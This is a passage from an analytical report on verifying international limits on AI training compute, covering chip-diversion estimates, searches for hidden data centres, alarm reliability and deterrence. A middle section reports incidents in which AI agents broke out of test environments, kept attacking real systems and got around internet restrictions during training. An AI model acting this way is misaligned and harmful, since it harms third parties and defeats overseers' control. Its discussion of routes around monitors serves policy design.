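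US export controls offer a rough test of chip accounting, since they forbid sending many advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Indictments and press investigations documented nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. The paper's median estimate of the true total is 660,000, about a third of all computing power in China, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

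Investigators found 45% of the diverted computing power if the median estimate of the total is right, 19% if the highest is right, and practically all of it if the lowest is right. These figures are the closest chip accounting has to a real-world detection rate, but nobody can observe the undetected part, and much of the evidence appeared after the chips had reached their buyers.

Trade records alone reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research organisation, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. At an assumed $20,000 per H100-equivalent, they would contain 670 H100-equivalents, or 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

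The other way is to look for the buildings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled more than 500 AI supercomputers from public data and estimated that these were only 10% to 20% of the total. This low coverage is a reason not to rely on public sources, but it is a poor guide to what a state could find, because the data was collected for statistics without an intelligence agency's resources, and most of the owners presumably had no treaty violation to hide.

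*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that satellites can detect most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because of their cooling equipment, but that the search becomes intractable as sites get smaller. It cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100-equivalents. These counts include only buildings that someone has labelled as data centres.

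When there are many candidate sites, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose one of 20,000 small sites is a hidden AI cluster, and a survey has a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate. It would flag about 200 innocent sites, and each flagged site would have less than a 0.5% chance of being the hidden cluster. If the cluster were instead one of 500 large sites, the same survey would flag about five innocent sites, and each flagged site would have about a 15% chance of being the cluster.

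Electricity use can help narrow the search for hidden data centres, but it becomes less useful each year as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chip performance per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a site that can power 10,000 H100-equivalents today could power about 41,000 in three years on the same electricity. The report also warns that a state might generate a good deal of power covertly, and that some methods of detecting underground construction can't distinguish data centres from other facilities.

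Good control of new chips would make it easier to search for hidden capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that if no new chips can reach unmonitored owners, the regulator needs to search only once, when the agreement starts.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, proposes an agreement built around this initial search, through which the United States and China could delay superintelligent AI until 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that most AI chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC would lead to the rest. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips this way.

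They would then move the chips to licensed data centres, called whitesites, where each side could send auditors to inspect the other's. The plan's options for monitoring these sites combine methods described above, including limits on data exchange between racks of chips, periodic wiping of their memory, and network taps with replay. Another option is zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let a developer prove it ran an approved program without revealing the data. According to *OVIG*, current proof systems require too much computation for routine training of large models. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

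The 98.5% is the share of chips tracked, not the probability of catching a violator. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If 98.5% of those were tracked, about 3 million would remain untracked, enough for 300 sites of 10,000 each, although they would not all belong to one owner.

The plan separately estimates how much computing power a covert Chinese project could collect if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement. If both sides work competently, it estimates an 80% chance that the project would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous proof. In the scenario branch that follows such a project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world total.

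The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of success in this scenario. Success means both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to matter, so a project could remain undetected and still fail for lack of chips. The chance of detection may therefore be lower than 90%. One reader objected that slowing the United States might satisfy China even if its own project failed, in which case the low chance of success would be a weaker deterrent than predicted in the plan.

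Chips in ordinary devices seem a smaller concern for now. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run spread over separate locations was about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models, and it still used specialised AI chips. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

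All of these figures are judgements about a future agreement, and no comparable search exists to test them against. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that chip tracking has so far performed much worse than 98.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Plan A assumes that both governments want the agreement and open the manufacturers' records. But the covert project in Plan A starts before the agreement, when the diverting government has a reason to falsify those records.

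### What an alarm is worth

The next table shows how strongly a regulator should believe an alarm from these methods, assuming a 10% prior probability of a violation. In the replay rows, a run has 10,000 segments, a violator hides work in 100 of them, and the regulator checks 1% of all segments. Any mismatch counts as an alarm. The replay rows differ only in how often an honest segment fails its check.

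| Method | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, 0.02% of honest segments fail | 64% | 2% | 32 | 78% |
| Replay, 0.1% fail | 67% | 10% | 7 | 44% |
| Replay, 1% fail | 86% | 63% | 1.4 | 13% |
| Power data, one five-minute stretch | 96% | 1% | 96 | 91% |
| Power data, any flagged stretch in a day | almost 100% | 94% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Chip records, few innocent discrepancies | 45% | 1% | 45 | 83% |
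| Chip records, many innocent discrepancies | 45% | 20% | 2.3 | 20% |

The 0.02% figure is the upper limit that *ReplayAudit*'s clean checks suggest, and 0.1% and 1% are assumptions about less controlled conditions. The power figures are based on Kimpson and colleagues' rates. For chip records, the hit rate follows from Epoch AI's median estimate. Both false alarm rates for chip records are invented, because nobody has published how often an honest owner's chips appear to be missing.

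Among the replay rows, the one with the highest hit rate provides the weakest evidence. When 1% of honest segments fail, the audit raises an alarm on 86% of violators, but some of those alarms are accidental, and it also accuses 63% of honest developers. A regulator with a response threshold of 50% should act on an alarm in the first replay row and ignore one in the other two. If deterrence had already lowered the prior to 2%, an alarm in the first row would leave the probability of a violation at 40%, so the regulator should ignore that alarm too.

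Checking more segments doesn't solve this problem, because it also turns up more honest errors. If 0.1% of honest segments fail, checking 5% of the run instead of 1% raises the hit rate to almost 100%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 39%, so the likelihood ratio drops from 7 to 2.5. The regulator would do better to require several mismatches before raising an alarm.

Suppose a day of power data counts as an alarm only if the monitor flags at least ten of its 288 five-minute stretches. If the errors are independent, a compliant developer would reach ten on roughly one day in 1,000. A developer that trains secretly for an hour would reach ten almost every time, which gives a likelihood ratio of around 1,000 instead of 1.1. But the errors may well not be independent, because legitimate work that resembles training in one stretch will probably resemble it in the next. A single unusual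 job could then give an honest developer ten flags in an hour.

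## Accidents, hidden routes and several suspects

A regulator with a good monitor may dismiss an alarm because it believes no developer would risk cheating while monitored. O'Neill's model supports this reasoning, but it assumes that every violation is a deliberate choice by a single known developer who understands the monitor and has nowhere else to cheat.

### Violations nobody chose

A developer can break a rule by accident. For example, an engineer may mislabel a job, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) may start work that nobody approved. Fear of a penalty may make developers more careful, but it reduces accidents much less than it reduces cheating.

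Suppose 16% of developers violate the rule deliberately each quarter and another 4% do so by accident. The regulator then announces a better monitor, which raises the hit rate from 50% to 90% and lowers the false alarm rate from 10% to 5%. Deliberate violations fall to 1%, while accidents stay at 4%. For 2,000 developers, the results are:

| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate violations | 320 | 20 |
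| Accidental violations | 80 | 80 |
| Alarms caused by deliberate violations | 160 | 18 |
| Alarms caused by accidents | 40 | 72 |
| False alarms | 160 | 95 |
| Probability of any violation after an alarm | 56% | 49% |
| Probability of a deliberate violation after an alarm | 44% | 10% |

Under the new monitor, four in five violations are accidents. A regulator that forgot about them would start from a prior of 1% and put the probability of a violation after an alarm at 15%, when it should be 49%. It would correctly conclude that the developer probably didn't cheat, but it would greatly overestimate the chance that the alarm was false.

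The relevant probability depends on the response. Halting the work limits the harm whatever the cause, so the regulator should compare the 49% with its threshold for a halt. A fine meant to punish cheating should depend on the 10%. When deciding on a fine, the regulator should count an alarm caused by an accident as a false alarm, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 18 to about 11.

Accidents, like committed violators, limit how far deterrence can weaken alarms as evidence. If 4% of developers have accidents, and responding to a false alarm is as bad as ignoring a true one, any alarm with a likelihood ratio above 24 justifies a response even when nobody cheats. The new monitor's ratio of 18 is too low, but reducing its false alarm rate to 3% would raise the ratio to 30.

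If the regulator acts on only some alarms, accidents can replace some of the cheating. With O'Neill's improved indicator, 12% of developers violate in equilibrium, because at that rate an alarm just justifies a response. If 4% of the developers who try to comply had accidents, and the regulator treated these like any other violation, only about 8% would cheat. Preventing the accidents would make alarms less worth acting on, and cheating would return to 12%. This assumes that the regulator can't tell accidents from cheating, though it often could by investigating.

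Several incidents in 2026 show how AI systems can exceed their limits without a company deciding that they should, though none involved a limit on computing power. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither it nor its testing partner knew about had left them connected. One model continued its attack after recognising that it had probably reached a real system. Anthropic considers its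 incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of model alignment.

Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April. If one of the three had traced the intrusion to Anthropic, it might have reasoned that a company with so much to lose would never do this, and wrongly concluded that someone else was impersonating it. Anthropic was responsible for the intrusion but had not intended it.

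Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that did 1,000 similar runs a quarter would have about a 4% chance of at least one incident each quarter, if the runs were independent. The chance is lower if incidents cluster, which they probably do, since four of the six came from the same test. It is higher if the review missed any incidents.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent got around the internet restrictions on an OpenAI training run and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The training already penalised this behaviour, but the agent did it anyway. A penalty for the company might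 have led to better controls, but it couldn't have deterred the bypass directly because the company didn't choose it.

The run did not stop automatically as expected, and there was confusion about whether to stop it. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a rule for such cases that doesn't depend on intent. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff must pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. The rule sets a low response threshold, since unresolved doubt is enough to require a pause.

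Inspectors can also contribute to an accident. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had not told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet, and it said this may have contributed to the actions.

### Secret and announced upgrades

Deterrence depends on which monitor developers believe the regulator has, but the likelihood ratio depends on the one it actually has. The next table uses the old and new monitors from the accident example.

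| Monitor in use | What developers believe | Developers in violation | Posterior after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | It is the old one | 20% | 56% |
| New | It is the new one | 5% | 49% |
| New | Half have heard about the upgrade | 12.5% | 72% |
| New | It is the old one | 20% | 82% |
| Old | It is the new one | 5% | 21% |

Secrecy makes the upgraded monitor's alarms far more convincing, as it does with O'Neill's indicators. In the last row, the regulator is bluffing, so it gets the deterrence but not the better evidence, and four out of five alarms are false.

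The regulator therefore has to estimate what developers know about an upgrade, which may differ from what it has told them. If they don't believe its announcement, the upgrade works like a secret one, and the regulator should keep its prior probability of cheating unchanged. If they learn of a secret upgrade through a leak, the regulator should lower that prior.

Announcing the upgrade prevents more violations than keeping it secret, but the regulator catches fewer violators. Among 1,000 developers, the secret monitor would detect 180 of 200 violations, while the announced one would detect 45 of 50. Secrecy makes more sense if the regulator can stop a violation before it does harm and wants to learn which developers are willing to cheat. The advantage is unlikely to last, because each time the regulator responds to a violation, developers get a hint about what it can see.

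In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) note that a secret improvement in information can only help the side that makes it, but an improvement the other side knows about can backfire. They consider it unrealistic, though, that the other side would be completely unaware of an improvement.

### Developers with uncertain motives

Weissenberger compares verifying with simply trusting the partner, and the comparison shows what verification achieves with each of his three types (committed violators, deterrable partners and committed compliers). Let w be the probability that the developer is a committed violator and d the probability that it is deterrable. Let V be what the regulator gains when a developer complies instead of violating unanswered. As before, A is the loss from acting against a compliant developer and B the loss from letting a violation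 pass. If the cut-off is strict enough to deter, then

gain from verifying = d × V + w × h × B − (1 − w) × f × A

The first term is the benefit of deterrence, the second is the benefit of catching committed violators, and the third is the cost of false accusations. If no developer can be deterred, verifying is worthwhile only when w/(1 − w) × h/f exceeds A/B. This is the same condition given earlier for acting on an alarm, with a prior that verification cannot change.

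Suppose w is 5%, d is 15%, h is 80% and f is 5%, with V = 1, A = 0.5 and B = 0.4. Deterrence contributes 0.15, catching violators 0.016 and false accusations −0.024. Deterrence provides about nine tenths of the benefit, but all correct alarms come from committed violators, and an alarm has a 46% chance of being correct. "They would not dare" is true of deterred developers, but an alarm may come from a developer who was not deterred.

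Weissenberger's category of committed violators includes both partners that no system could deter and partners that the current system is too weak to deter. An upgrade may lead some of the second group to comply. If it raised h to 90% and lowered f to 2%, the probability that an alarm indicated a violation would be 70% if all the committed violators kept violating, but only 54% if half of them started to comply.

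A regulator that doubts whether deterrence works can also choose a cut-off that catches more violators without weakening deterrence. Suppose an accusation harms a developer equally whether or not it is guilty. Deterrence then depends on how much a violation increases the risk of an accusation, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate (h − f). With the square-root monitor described earlier, a cut-off with a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 16% deters exactly as well as one with rates of 60% and 36%, because both differences are 24 percentage points. The first, which Weissenberger calls the optimistic design, produces fewer false accusations if deterrence works. The second, his pessimistic design, catches more violators if deterrence fails. He acknowledges the objection that the pessimistic design prepares for a violation that, according to the analysis, will not happen. But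 preparing for one is reasonable if the regulator is unsure of the developer's motives.

Weissenberger wrote in January 1991, when American views of the Soviet Union were changing and some experts had begun to argue for less strict verification. In his model, the case for verification weakens as the partner becomes more likely to comply without it. He saw the model as a way to weigh uncertainty about whether the change in the Soviet Union would last.

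### Routes around the monitor

A developer deterred from cheating on a monitored cluster may still cheat elsewhere. Baker and colleagues argue that a violator will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection, so the detection rate of the whole system is the risk on that route.

This affects what an alarm at the monitored cluster is worth. Let s be the share of violators who use that cluster. They set off an alarm with probability h. The others violate elsewhere, so their monitored clusters look like those of compliant developers and set off alarms with probability f. The likelihood ratio for a violation anywhere is therefore

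(s × h + (1 − s) × f) / f = 1 + s × (h/f − 1)

For a monitor with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%, and with 10% of developers violating somewhere, the results are:

| Violators who use the monitored cluster | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Posterior after an alarm | Posterior after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 | 83% | 1% |
| 50% | 23 | 72% | 6% |
| 10% | 5.4 | 38% | 9% |
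| 1% | 1.4 | 14% | 10% |
| None | 1 | 10% | 10% |

If every violator avoids the cluster, neither an alarm nor a clean result there provides evidence about whether the developer is cheating, however good the monitor is. Even if the regulator knows that nobody dares to cheat on the cluster, it would be wrong to infer that developers comply. Alarms would become rarer after an upgrade whether it deterred violators or only moved them elsewhere, so a regulator can't measure deterrence by counting alarms at its best-monitored site.

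Accidents are an exception, because they don't avoid monitors. An alarm at a cluster that every cheat avoids may still reveal a real accident.

Violators choose the route where they are least likely to be caught, so the regulator should try to equalize the chance of detection across routes rather than spend the same amount on each. Suppose it has $40 million, and each million raises the chance of detection by three percentage points at known clusters but by only one point at hidden sites. If it splits the money equally, the chances are 60% and 20%, and violators use hidden sites. If it spends $10 million on clusters and $30 million on hidden sites, both chances are 30%, so a violator's risk rises by half on the same budget.

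Equal chances of detection are best only if the routes are otherwise equally attractive to violators. A hidden site may be slower and more expensive to run than a known cluster. Suppose a successful violation is worth 1 at the cluster and 0.5 at the hidden site, and getting caught at either means a loss of 1. If the chance of detection is 20% at the hidden site and 40% at the cluster, a violation is worth 0.2 on average at both. Raising the cluster's chance of detection above 40% therefore achieves nothing until the regulator also gets better at finding hidden sites. Once the two routes are equally attractive, some violators may use the cluster again, and its alarms become useful evidence again.

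Among the six layers of verification, whistleblower programmes have an advantage because they can expose a violation on any route. A developer that moves its work from a known cluster to a hidden site still needs people who know about the site and could report it.

Baker and colleagues also note that their weakest-route rule ignores small violations on several routes that add up to a large one. Whether splitting a violation helps the developer depends on how the chance of detection increases with size. Under random sampling with equal rates on both routes, splitting makes no difference, because the total number of violating segments stays the same. But small violations can fall within a sensor's margin of error. If a full-sized violation has a 40% chance of detection and one half that size has a 10% chance, splitting the violation across two separate routes reduces the overall chance of detection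 from 40% to 19%.

### Several suspects

A regulator may also learn that someone has trained a large model but not know who. For example, a powerful model that no developer has declared might appear, or an intelligence report might describe a secret project without identifying its owner.

Baliga and colleagues study this problem for cyberattacks. In their model, at most one of several suspects gets an opportunity to attack, and only that suspect knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees evidence that may point to the culprit, to an innocent suspect or to no attack. The defender gains from retaliating against the culprit but loses from retaliating against anyone else, so it retaliates only if it is sure enough of a suspect's guilt. Besides missing attacks and raising false alarms, the defender can attribute a real attack to the wrong suspect, an error called *misidentification*.

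For hidden training, the suspects are developers and the defender is the regulator. Suppose the evidence fits developers A and B equally well, and each had a 10% chance of carrying out the run. Each is then 50% likely to be the culprit. If A becomes more aggressive and its chance rises to 30%, the probability that A is guilty rises to 75% and the probability for B falls to 25%. The regulator is then less willing to act against B, so B also becomes more willing to train in secret.

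Violations don't increase without limit, because suspicion depends on how the developers compare with each other. If all of them became twice as likely to violate, each would look at least as suspicious as before. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium.

Real cases include both mistaken attribution and deliberate deception. In 1998, the United States attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before learning that three teenagers were responsible. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence made its attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics look like the work of North Korea.

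Baliga and colleagues find that four kinds of improvement never weaken deterrence in their model:

- Reducing false alarms makes the remaining alarms more incriminating.
- Detecting attacks that the defender used to miss helps if it always identifies the culprit correctly.
- Detecting more attacks by every suspect equally helps if the evidence points to the culprit as reliably as before.
- Missing an attack is better than detecting it through evidence too weak to justify a response against the culprit.

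Detecting more hidden training runs can, surprisingly, make evidence less convincing. Suppose some of A's training runs leave traces that usually point to B. The regulator is never sure enough to respond against A, so A loses nothing when the regulator finds these traces. But because the traces could have come from A, they are weaker evidence against B when B really is responsible. A regulator still shouldn't ignore hidden training runs, since finding one may allow it to stop the run even if it can't punish anyone.

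Two kinds of improvement in verification can backfire. One is detecting more attacks whose culprits are hard to identify. Baliga and colleagues give an example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers, but their numbers apply equally well to hidden training runs by two actors, A and B. In each period, there are three equally likely possibilities: A has an opportunity for a hidden run, B has one, or neither does. The regulator responds only if it is more than 75% sure who is responsible.

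At first, the regulator misses a third of all hidden runs. The rest of A's hidden runs all leave the first type of evidence. The rest of B's are equally likely to leave the first type or a second type, which only B's runs leave. A uses 80% of its opportunities and B uses 50%. A is therefore guilty with 76% probability if the regulator finds the first type of evidence, and B is certainly guilty if it finds the second. The regulator responds in both cases.

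A new survey then reveals all of A's runs, but those it used to miss now leave the second type of evidence. Deterrence collapses in four steps:

1. The second type now points to B with only 38% probability, so the regulator stops acting on it.
2. B no longer risks a response and uses every opportunity.
3. Because B violates more often, the first type now points to A with only 62% probability, and the regulator stops acting on that too.
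4. A also uses every opportunity.

The example shows that better detection can destroy deterrence, but whether deterrence collapses completely depends on the threshold for a response. If 60% certainty were enough, B would still use every opportunity, while the regulator would continue to act against A, whose behaviour would not change.

Refining evidence that is already strong enough to act on can also weaken deterrence, even with only one suspect. In another example from Baliga and colleagues, an alarm has a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 25%. With a response threshold of 50%, the suspect attacks 25% of the time. The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that appears in a quarter of attacks and proves the suspect's guilt. An alarm without the code is now weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 3, so the defender acts on fewer of these alarms and attacks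 rise to 33%. The defender is worse off because the extra attacks harm it more than certainty in some cases helps it. However, if the code appeared in more than a third of attacks, the certain response to it would deter them all.

A regulator should ask whether new evidence would identify the owner of a training run as well as reveal the run. A satellite survey might find an unregistered data centre without showing who controls it. Serial numbers tied to reliable ownership records would be more useful for deterrence, though a developer could buy chips through intermediaries so that someone else is listed as the owner.

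Developers may also imitate each other on purpose. Baliga and colleagues find that, other things being equal, a suspect is more attractive to imitate if it is more aggressive or easier to identify. Evidence against an easily identified suspect looks especially convincing, so it diverts more suspicion from the real culprit. A developer planning a hidden run might therefore place it in a country that the regulator already distrusts.

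An agreement that monitors only the two strongest AI powers has a similar weakness. Baliga and colleagues criticise American cyber strategy for concentrating on China and Russia. They argue that this encourages other attackers, whose activity then makes China and Russia less suspect. If smaller developers could do large training runs without much risk, a run of unknown origin would be weaker evidence against either power.

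In the model, giving the regulator a more severe response as an option always strengthens deterrence, while giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence. A regulator that is unsure who is responsible may choose the milder response where it would previously have used the severe one, and developers will expect this. A letter asking for an explanation can therefore weaken deterrence if it replaces a penalty, although it still helps when the regulator would otherwise have done nothing.

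Some responses don't require the regulator to know who is responsible. If it can locate the data centre, it can shut it down or confiscate the chips, and the owner bears the loss even if it is never identified. Attribution then matters less for deterrence, provided the developer would lose more with the chips than it expected to gain from the run. If the regulator has found only the finished model, it can't respond this way, and a developer that expects to remain one suspect among several has less reason to comply.

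## Advance commitments and follow-up tests

A regulator that decides how to respond only after each alarm cannot reduce violations below a certain level. A regulator can get below that level by committing to a response before any evidence arrives, or by answering an alarm with a further test, which it can justify on much weaker evidence than a penalty.

### How often a regulator must promise to respond

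Suppose a violation is worth g to the developer, and a response costs the developer S whether or not it is guilty. Unlike in O'Neill's main example, a violator keeps its gain even if the regulator responds. The regulator promises to respond to a share r of alarms. A violator then expects to lose h × r × S, and a compliant developer expects to lose f × r × S to false alarms. Complying is at least as good as violating if the difference between these losses is at least g, which means

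r ≥ g / ((h − f) × S)

With g = 1 and S = 4, two monitors compare as follows:

| | h = 60%, f = 10% | h = 90%, f = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that must draw a response | 50% | 29% |
| Compliant developers who set off an alarm | 10% | 5% |
| Compliant developers who suffer a response | 5% | 1.5% |

The better monitor deters cheating with fewer responses, and compliant developers benefit most. A heavier penalty also allows fewer responses, but it doesn't help compliant developers. If S doubled to 8, the regulator could respond to half as many alarms, but each wrongful response would do twice the harm, so a compliant developer's expected loss would stay at 0.2 with the weaker monitor and 0.06 with the better one. In general, this loss is g/(h/f − 1), so it depends only on the temptation, g, and the likelihood ratio, h/f.

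Even if the regulator firmly commits to responding to every alarm, the weaker monitor can't deter a developer whose gain is above 2, while the better one can deter gains of up to 3.4.

A promise would also help in O'Neill's main example. With the improved indicator and no promise, the regulator responds to 62% of alarms, and 116 of 1,000 developers cheat. If it could commit to responding to 66%, any violation would have a 50% chance of drawing a response, and no developer would gain enough from cheating to risk it. Wrongful accusations would rise from 55 to 66, while violations would fall from 116 to zero.

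If the promise works and nobody cheats, every alarm is false. With the weaker monitor in the table, 1,000 compliant developers set off 100 alarms, and the regulator has promised to penalise 50 of the developers flagged. It knows that all 50 are innocent and would rather let them go, but doing so would undo the deterrence.

### Maschler's announcement and O'Neill's objection

Maschler argued in his work on inspection quotas that the inspector should announce its strategy first. von Stengel restates this result and extends it to repeated violations. In his version, the regulator uses a roulette wheel with publicly known odds to decide whether to inspect in each period. A regulator can naturally announce its strategy this way, but a developer with a legal duty to comply can hardly announce that it will violate.

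The regulator should announce the same odds of inspection it would have used without an announcement. Those odds make the developer indifferent between complying and violating. The developer violates some of the time if there is no announcement, but after one it complies as long as the regulator has inspections left, because the regulator could always make compliance strictly better by raising the odds slightly.

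In the earlier example of two quarters and one inspection, a caught violation is half as bad for the regulator as a missed one. Without an announcement, the developer has a 78% chance of violating at some point. With an announcement, it complies in the first quarter and violates in the second only if the inspection was already used up by a spin of the wheel, which happens one time in three. The regulator's expected loss falls from 0.67 to 0.33, and the developer does no worse. In Dresher's zero-sum version, the announcement would not benefit the regulator.

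O'Neill objected that nothing holds a government to such an announcement. In models like Maschler's, the government irrevocably announces its threshold before it examines the evidence. It must therefore sometimes accuse a state that it believes is innocent, even though silence would preserve the treaty and serve the government better. O'Neill agreed that a government would benefit if it could make the threat credible. But he thought modellers should not assume that the commitment is binding unless they could identify a real political mechanism behind it.

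His objection is stronger against promises to punish than against promises to inspect. Von Stengel's inspections always catch a violation in the same period and never raise a false alarm, so the regulator only has to inspect to keep the promise. Anyone can check that it does by watching the wheel and seeing whether an inspector arrives. A promise to act on alarms from an imperfect monitor is harder to keep because it requires harming innocent developers. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) adds false alarms and missed violations to games in which the inspector moves first, but it still assumes that the inspector can commit.

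### What could bind a regulator

A statute could prescribe the response and give the regulator no power to waive it. Courts could then order a reluctant agency to carry it out. This works within one country, although the legislature can repeal the statute if the penalties become embarrassing. Between rival states, no court has comparable power, and either side can leave the agreement.

A government could also delegate the decision to an independent body that is less averse to false accusations. Suppose its head considers a false accusation only a quarter as bad as a missed violation, so the cost ratio k is 0.25 instead of 1. With O'Neill's improved indicator, the body would respond to 65% of alarms, and cheating would fall from 12% to 3%. The body doesn't have to promise to respond, because its own values make it more willing to act, but the government must promise to leave the head in office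 after an unpopular decision.

Automatic steps are binding because they change what happens if nobody makes a decision. For example, a training licence could lapse after an unexplained alarm unless an official signs a renewal. The official could still let the training continue, but would have to do so openly and take responsibility for it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing training runs works this way, but the company set the rule for itself and can change it.

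A regulator that deals with many developers may keep its commitment to act on alarms in order to protect its reputation. Letting one innocent developer go has a small immediate benefit but may lead hundreds of others to doubt that the regulator will enforce the rule. This works only if developers can see when the regulator ignores an alarm, so it would have to publish how many alarms occurred and how many it acted on. Two states that face one serious alarm in ten years have no such record to protect.

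A binding rule can also commit the regulator to a mistake. Suppose the regulator promises to respond to 50% of alarms from the weaker monitor, but the actual false alarm rate is 20% instead of the assumed 10%. The regulator would then penalise 10% of compliant developers and still fail to deter violations, because a violation would gain the developer 1 and add only 0.8 to its expected loss. The rule therefore needs a date for remeasuring the error rates, and that date should not depend on any particular alarm.

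### Punishing by rule instead of by belief

Criminal courts face the same tension between deterring future crimes and judging the person in front of them. *Judicial Mechanism Design* (Siegel and Strulovici, 2021) examines which system of penalties would serve society best if the court could commit to one in advance. In the model, the defendant knows whether he is guilty, but the court sees only imperfect evidence.

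The proposed solution resembles a plea bargain followed by a trial. A defendant who admits guilt receives a moderate sentence that need not depend on the evidence. One who claims innocence goes free if the likelihood ratio of the evidence is below a cut-off, and receives the highest permitted sentence if it is above. This all-or-nothing trial deters the guilty from lying as much as possible with the least harm to the innocent.

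For AI, the plea would be a reduced penalty for developers who report their own violations. Suppose every alarm from the better monitor in the table brings a penalty of 4. A violator who denies the violation expects to lose 3.6, so it would rather confess for a penalty of 3.5. A compliant developer expects to lose only 0.2, so it does not confess. The regulator then knows that everyone who denies a violation is innocent, but it must still penalise the 5% of them who set off an alarm, because otherwise violators would deny too.

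The decision to punish here does not depend on how probable guilt is. Siegel and Strulovici show that, under their assumptions, any system without this structure is worse than some system that has it, whatever the prior. They suggest that the value of commitment may explain why courts separate fact-finding from sentencing, and why jurors often don't know what punishment will follow a conviction.

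An AI regulator could copy this separation. A technical panel would report only whether the evidence passed a published cut-off, and another office would apply a published schedule of responses. The panel would have no reason to ask whether a developer would risk cheating when the monitor is so good. That question matters when the regulator chooses the cut-off and the schedule, but asking it again after each alarm would undo the deterrence.

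The model assumes that changing the penalties does not change the evidence, which Siegel and Strulovici acknowledge is a strong assumption. It may fail for developers, because one that faces a harsher penalty may delete more of its records. Siegel and Strulovici also show that if a small share of guilty defendants still claim innocence, a system can come close to the best result without asking anyone to punish a defendant they believe is innocent. With the better monitor and a 50% response threshold, about 5% of the developers who deny a violation would have to be guilty for an alarm to justify a penalty.

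### Adding a second test

Follow-up tests reduce the need for advance commitment because the regulator can justify running one even when the probability of a violation is low. Suppose the prior probability of a violation is 2%, and the first monitor has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. An alarm raises the probability to 25%, which is too low to justify halting a cluster but high enough to justify an investigation. The regulator then runs an independent test with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. If that test also raises an alarm, the probability rises to 94%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 3%.

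Among 10,000 developers, 200 violate. The first monitor flags 160 of them and 490 compliant developers. The regulator then runs the detailed follow-up test on these 650 developers instead of all 10,000. The test confirms the alarm for 144 of the violators and about 10 of the compliant developers, and it clears the other roughly 480 compliant developers.

The second test is worth buying only if its result could change the regulator's decision. With the earlier threshold of 80% for halting the cluster, the test is worth buying after a first alarm if it costs less than about 16% of the loss from a missed violation. After a clean first result it is worth nothing, because even an alarm from the second test would leave the probability of a violation at 16%, too low for the regulator to halt the cluster.

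Requiring two alarms lowers the hit rate from 80% to 72%, but it also lowers the false alarm rate to only 0.1%. With g = 1 and S = 4, a regulator that penalised after the first alarm would have to promise to act on 33% of alarms, and would wrongly penalise 167 of 10,000 compliant developers. If it waited for the second alarm, it would have to promise to act on 35% of double alarms, and would wrongly penalise three or four. The second promise is much easier to believe, because keeping it would mean knowingly penalising far fewer compliant developers.

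The second test also helps a regulator that can't commit in advance. If punishing a compliant developer is as bad as missing a violation, the test lowers the minimum violation rate from about 6% to 0.1%. The regulator should tell developers in advance how it will respond to a second alarm, so that the investigation doesn't simply replace a penalty.

### When both tests make the same mistake

The 94% figure depends on the tests' errors being independent. An unusual but legal workload might draw more power than expected and also fail a replay because it uses custom code. The second test would then often repeat the first one's false alarms.

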